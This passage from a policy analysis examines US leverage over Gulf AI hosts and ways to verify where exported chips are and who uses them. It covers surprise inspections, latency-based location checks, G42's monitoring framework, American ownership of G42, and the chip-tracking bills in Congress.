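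The open alternatives are good but still weaker than the best American models. In July 2026, British and American government researchers tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe the test, conclude that a government can do much routine cyber defence with such a model. They estimate that the machines to run one for ministries and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting one to a national language would cost under $10 million. They consider training a leading model, which costs far more, unrealistic for almost every country.

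Even Britain, which is rich and has strong AI researchers, has a national AI supercomputer that draws only about five megawatts. A cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to negotiate guarantees of access in advance, and to use at least two suppliers plus an open model whose weights they store at home. In June 2026 the White House told American national security agencies to use models from several suppliers, so a host that does the same is not necessarily moving towards China.

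Chinese open models carry risks too. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their next models. In July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models, and if it pressed hosts to adopt those limits, their use of Chinese models would depend on American permission as well.

Saudi Arabia keeps a Chinese option in its infrastructure. The Saudi operator STC still uses Huawei's 5G equipment, although Washington has objected to Huawei's role in Saudi phone networks since 2019. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could ask Washington for guarantees together, as they have bargained together over oil, but *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that they are competing to build similar data centres. This competition makes it easier for Washington to offer each country separate terms.

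### Whether leverage wears out with use

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that repeated cutoffs make customers leave faster. CEPA, a Washington research institute that studies Europe, says that European and Asian customers are already looking for "less erratic" sources of AI, and that open models attract them because no country can suddenly ban their use. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), which CEPA published in October, found that the June shutoff was still increasing Europe's desire for its own AI. The opportunities for such damage are growing, as BIS used export controls more as a tool of foreign policy in 2025 and early 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

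Satellite navigation is a useful precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with Washington for decades. But Galileo only began service in 2016, and European phones still use GPS alongside it.

People who doubt that American leverage wears out can point to what hosts have done since June. Humain announced a larger Nvidia cloud in October, and G42 has spent months looking for American shareholders. In April, before the order, an index by the Center for a New American Security suggested that more than half of the national AI projects it tracked had an American partner. On this view, hosts complain but keep buying because no other chips match American ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*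 (2026) argues that this advantage will not last, because developers are learning to do more with fewer chips and a growing grey market supplies buyers whom Washington refuses.

The earlier invented example, in which future American deliveries are worth $30 billion to a host, helps reconcile the two arguments. Suppose the host now expects to lose a tenth of that value to cutoffs but trusts the rival to deliver.

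| Rival's best offer | Leverage if the host trusts the supplier ($ billion) | Leverage if it expects cutoffs ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the American value | 24 | 21 |
| Four-fifths of the American value | 6 | 3 |

The same amount of distrust reduces the supplier's leverage by an eighth while the rival is weak, but by half once the rival has nearly caught up. Washington could therefore damage its position for years without seeing chip sales fall.

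Continued orders for Nvidia chips are weak evidence of whether hosts trust Washington, because Huawei makes so few chips that even a host that had lost all trust would keep buying from Nvidia. Hosts' choice of models is a better test, since they can switch to a Chinese one today. Many customers would choose open models anyway because they are cheap, so researchers would need to compare foreign customers with American ones. Both groups lost access to Fable 5 in June, but only foreign customers have to fear another order aimed at them. If they have since moved more of their important work than American customers have to models they can run themselves, that would suggest that the order reduced their trust in Washington somewhat. If both groups have moved at the same rate, price or the outage itself is a better explanation.

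Small chip orders would also help show whether American leverage weakens with use, because Huawei can fill them. New contracts would help too, because a worried host should ask for a lower price or a guarantee of supply. The strongest evidence will come only when Huawei can export in volume. If leverage does weaken with use, countries that Washington has cut off or kept waiting should then switch to Huawei sooner than similar countries it has supplied without interruption or delay.

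## Checking a host instead of trusting it

If the United States can see where its chips are and who uses them, it needs to know less about a host's intentions. How much this helps depends on the type of failure. An inspection can reveal that a server is missing, but a copied model is harder to detect because the original stays in place. Inspections can't protect a building from missiles, so the table covers only the other four failures.

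| Safeguard | Diversion of chips | Forbidden remote users | Theft of model weights | Misuse or seizure by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Finds missing chips at the next visit | Finds them only with access to customer records | Rarely finds it | Confirms a seizure afterwards |
| Identity checks on customers | No help | Finds open renters, often misses front companies | No help | No help |
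| Location checks | Finds chips that have left the region | No help | No help | No help if the chips stay put |
| Security standards for weights | No help | No help | Makes theft slower and easier to notice | Little help |
| American operator | Notices missing servers | Can see accounts and close them | Can restrict and record access | Can refuse a job, cannot stop a seizure |

### Licence conditions and visits

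An export licence can require a buyer to report where its chips are, refuse certain customers and admit inspectors. BIS then carries out an end-use check, sending an export control officer, usually based at an American embassy, to see whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. These conditions apply only when a buyer needs a licence, so they do not cover the chips that G42 has been free to buy without one since July 2026.

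An officer does not have to count every chip. Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips and someone has removed 100 of them. If the officer picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

The same sample would work about as well at a site ten times larger, as long as 1% of its chips were missing. But the visit has to be a surprise, or the owner can borrow servers from another site and swap the labels. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill's March 2026 version asks only for "periodic" audits, which a data centre could prepare for. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for the same reason.

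BIS also has few people to send. It had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025 and ran checks in 60 countries, according to congress.wiki, a website that summarises bills. *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reported that many officers cover several countries and that dozens of countries have none. BIS's head of enforcement said the agency sometimes flies in agents from the United States instead (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says*, 2024).

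The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked Congress for many more officers. For fiscal 2026 it requested enough money to have 30 abroad. For fiscal 2027 it asked to add 40, as part of a budget increase from $235 million to $450 million, according to the legal news site Mondaq. BIS probably did not get everything it requested for fiscal 2026. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the cost of its defence-related work alone at $239 million, more than its whole budget for that year.

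More officers would make diversion riskier, but they would help less against remote access. An American officer abroad has no police powers and needs the host's permission to enter a building. Once inside, the officer can read a server's serial number but cannot tell from the server who has logged in.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

The operator of a data centre can check a customer much as a bank does, by asking for registration papers, tracing the owners up to the ultimate parent company, and comparing the names with the Entity List and similar lists. It should repeat the check when the customer changes hands or asks for many more chips. These checks catch a Chinese company that signs the contract openly, but often miss a front company whose registered owners are relatives or people paid to lend their names.

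The operator can also look at how a customer uses the machines. Training a large model takes many connected chips running for weeks, and the operator can see which chips exchange data without reading any of it. Suppose a Chinese developer sets up ten front companies in Singapore, and each rents 200 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each company stays below the 300-chip level at which BIS's November 2026 restrictions apply. But if the developer trains one model on all 2,000 chips, the ten accounts have to exchange large amounts of data, and the operator can ask why seemingly unrelated companies are doing so. Running a finished model doesn't require the accounts to exchange data, so ten accounts that did only that would look ordinary.

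Large cloud companies already check their customers, and the November restrictions give other operators a strong reason to do the same. But operators also have a motive not to report a suspicious customer, because they would lose the rent, and a small operator may have no other tenant.

### Timing a chip's replies

In a location check, a trusted server called a landmark times how long a chip takes to answer a message. The message is a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time, and another computer cannot answer for the chip without the key.

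Light travels through about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the whole round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most half of that going one way:

(10 ÷ 2) milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond = 1,000 kilometres

The chip must therefore be within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and the chip and network equipment add delay. Both effects can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

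Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the strait. If smugglers have taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the signal's round trip over fibre will take at least 26 milliseconds. Even a perfect radio link, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, would need 17 milliseconds, so the chip would fail a 10-millisecond test either way.

The landmark has to be in the right place. If a chip answers a landmark in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away, but it could be in Iran, whose coast is less than 300 kilometres away. Ruling out Iran would require an answer within about 2 milliseconds.

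*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared several ways of locating chips. It judged them on accuracy, security, whether an outsider could verify the result, and whether inspectors could repeat the check. The timing method and physical visits rated highest, above video inspections and having owners post chips in for examination. Timing is cheaper than visiting and easier to scale as the number of chips grows. But CSET wants inspectors to follow up, because the timing check only produces leads. A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network with no outside connection.

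CSET also warns that the method's weaknesses have received too little attention. Because chips change hands, a regulator that finds one in Thailand learns little unless it knows where the chip should be. CSET therefore recommends that a single body track every chip's intended location. The method also doesn't detect remote access, so the 36,000 chips that ByteDance reportedly rented in Malaysia would have passed every test.

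Nvidia is introducing a limited form of location checking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that a year later Nvidia said cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool, so that BIS could audit the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia announced no such requirement for American cloud companies or for firms that buy chips for their own use. Smugglers will not install the tool voluntarily, so someone at Nvidia has to notice when chips it sold never appear in the system.

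### Protecting model weights

Operators protect model weights by encrypting them, giving few employees access, recording every access and limiting how fast data can leave the building. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the operator limits the outgoing connection to one megabyte per second. A thief would need the whole connection for more than 11 days, which would give the operator time to notice. The limit is less useful at a busy site that needs a faster connection to answer millions of users, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a storage drive.

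The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a catalogue of security measures, SP 800-53. An auditor can check whether a data centre has put them in place, but not whether somebody copied a model before the audit or will bribe an engineer after it. The diffusion rule set a security standard for approved buyers and controlled model weights. Since BIS withdrew it, protection has depended mostly on licence conditions and on what AI companies demand when they place their models abroad.

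This is one reason to want an American company running the site. Its staff can hold the encryption keys, read the access records, and act on what they see without waiting for an inspector. But the company's managers also want to keep their customers and stay on good terms with the host. Many of the technicians will live in the host country, where its intelligence service can pressure them or their families.

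### G42's monitoring system

G42 plans to combine several of these safeguards under the name Assurance Compute Framework. The National (2026) reported that G42 released the details on 23 February 2026. The plan is linked to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply of AI technology, and G42 wants other member countries to copy it.

G42 announced that the system will check where its advanced American chips are, who physically controls them and whether each use is authorised. The chips will run in a "Regulated Technology Environment", where G42 screens staff, restricts access, keeps continuous records and separates regulated work from other work. G42 says these controls follow the principles of SP 800-53. It also plans to use cryptography for "token-level tracking" of how customers use the chips, but does not define "token". If it means the fragments of text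 that language models read and write, the tracking could measure how heavily customers use a finished model but would be a poor way to follow the training of a new one.

Jacob Helberg of the State Department told Congress that week that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using its clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules. According to TNW, he called the arrangement "unprecedented" and said it might spread to the other Pax Silica countries.

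Such a system would fill the largest gap left by visits and location checks, because it would cover how chips are used as well as where they are. A Chinese company that rented chips through a front company in Dubai might pass G42's identity check, but an unusually large training job might later show up in the records. An American official with access to the same records could then ask about the job without travelling to Abu Dhabi.

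The public description of the framework leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. G42 announced an "intent" to build the framework and gave no completion date. It did not say whether American officials will see the original records or G42's summary of them, or what happens if they find a breach. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* makes a similar complaint from a customer's point of view and asks for evidence such as administrator lists and service logs. When G42 got its chip licence in November 2025, it said the licence built on a common operating picture that the two countries had developed, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, but three months later it announced that it would establish one.

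Helberg's description covers only clusters that G42 owns in the UAE. It leaves out chips owned by Emirati ministries and the armed forces, and any that G42 runs in other countries.

Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee object that G42 is helping to design its own surveillance. G42 says it "pioneered" the Regulated Technology Environment, which it describes as approved under BIS guidelines and developed under the guidance of both governments. Even without deliberate cheating, engineers tend to measure what their systems already record, and a standard built that way may leave out whatever G42 finds expensive or embarrassing to report.

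G42 can fairly answer that somebody has to go first and that nobody else knows its machines as well. Regulators in many industries start from standards that companies wrote. Based on CSET's advice on location checks, a reasonable division of work would be for the company to help design the system and for an independent, BIS-certified body to run the servers that collect the evidence. American officials could also test the system by setting up a front company and trying to rent a few hundred chips. If G42 accepted the front company as a customer and nobody in Washington noticed, officials would learn more than they could from any document about the framework.

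### What American ownership adds

G42's licence-free access expires in April 2027, and it has discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. American export law already covers its chips, because the law still applies when American technology changes owners. An American majority shareholder would mainly give Washington more power over the people who run the company. A US court can order an American parent company to hand over records it controls, even if a subsidiary keeps them abroad, and prosecutors can charge the parent's executives. The parent could also replace G42's chief executive or bring in outside auditors.

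The Emirati subsidiary would still legally be an Emirati company, and many American rules would apply to it only through its owner. American sanctions on Iran are an exception because they also apply to foreign companies that Americans own or control. This would be a real additional restriction on G42, since the UAE has long traded with Iran.

Who buys the stake matters as much as how large it is. A cloud company with its own engineers in the building would learn a lot about G42's customers, but a group of American pension funds could own 60% of the shares and learn almost nothing, especially if Sheikh Tahnoon kept special voting rights or a contract to manage the business. Either arrangement might qualify under the term "U.S. company", which BIS has not defined.

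TNW argues that ownership attracts G42 because it never needs renewing and turns a licence into "a property right". That is true of the shares, but BIS could still change its rules and make an American-owned G42 apply for chip licences.

American ownership could even reduce the amount of checking. A licence application lets officials ask questions before the chips leave. If they exempt G42 from licences indefinitely after a sale, as they have exempted the American companies on the UAE list, they will lose that opportunity and rely on trust in a shareholder.

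After the sale, the Emirati state would still supply the site's electricity, command the police and decide which foreigners get visas. If it sent officers into a data hall, the guards would almost certainly let them in, whoever owned the shares. An American operator with the encryption keys might lock the stored models before anyone could copy them, but the chips would still be there and still work. The owner could sue for compensation. The sale would also leave Americans with billions of dollars more at risk in Abu Dhabi.

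### The chip bills in Congress

Congress is close to making some of these checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. It had already approved the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China, by 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. In July, Senate negotiators agreed to put both into the annual defence bill along with the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

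A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote within days. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and require businesses to track their chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said it would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. These measures were not yet law when the text was released, but they have a good chance of becoming law because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

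For hosts, the most important parts are tracking and remote access. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced chip sent abroad. The department could choose a software check, a hardware feature or visits by auditors. In June, Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered an amendment that would have the department start by studying ways to tell whether someone has "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip. Including access makes the task much harder, because data from a chip can show where it is but not who ultimately owns the customer.

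Supporters argue that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling with manual checks alone. The bureau's staffing supports this argument, as it had only 11 officers abroad in 2025. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Washington institute FDD, says BIS needs technical tools that help companies find and report diverted chips.

The chip industry fought the bills for most of the year. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In September Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip measures (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that "of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not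 confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia's decision to use Fleet Intelligence for BIS audits makes Foster's account more believable. The cost and the weaknesses that CSET describes are better objections than infeasibility.

Nvidia softened its position. On 1 December it said it was confident that Congress could set suitable limits on which chips go to countries of concern, and how many. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee two days later that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that the company had followed the rules.

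The loudest foreign objection to the three bills has come from Beijing, which called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has also objected as a customer. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained hidden ways to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that the chip contained any.

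Friendly buyers have reasons to share that worry. A location check does not disable a chip, but a government that remembers the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models may suspect that a shut-off will follow. Precise location records would also be valuable to an enemy. The UAE, which is dispersing its data centres to protect them from Iran, will not want a list of the new addresses on a server that hackers could reach. The timing method can address this concern if officials ask only for the country, since a circle 1,000 kilometres wide in each direction is too large to help a missile crew find a target. Inspectors would lose some accuracy but would still learn that a chip had gone to China.

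### A host that changes its mind

If all these safeguards work, American officials might find nothing wrong at a data centre in Riyadh for five years. That record would not show whether the host will keep its promise for decades or break it in the sixth year. Even the host's leaders may not know, because the decision may fall to a successor or result from a war that has not started.

Monitoring also depends on the host's consent. International inspectors watched North Korea's frozen nuclear complex at Yongbyon for eight years, until the government expelled them in December 2002. Other countries knew at once that something had changed, but North Korea still had the reactor and the spent fuel, and it tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. If a host disconnected its chips from the landmarks and sent the American staff home, Washington would know within hours and could stop the next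 shipment, but the host would still have every chip it had already received.
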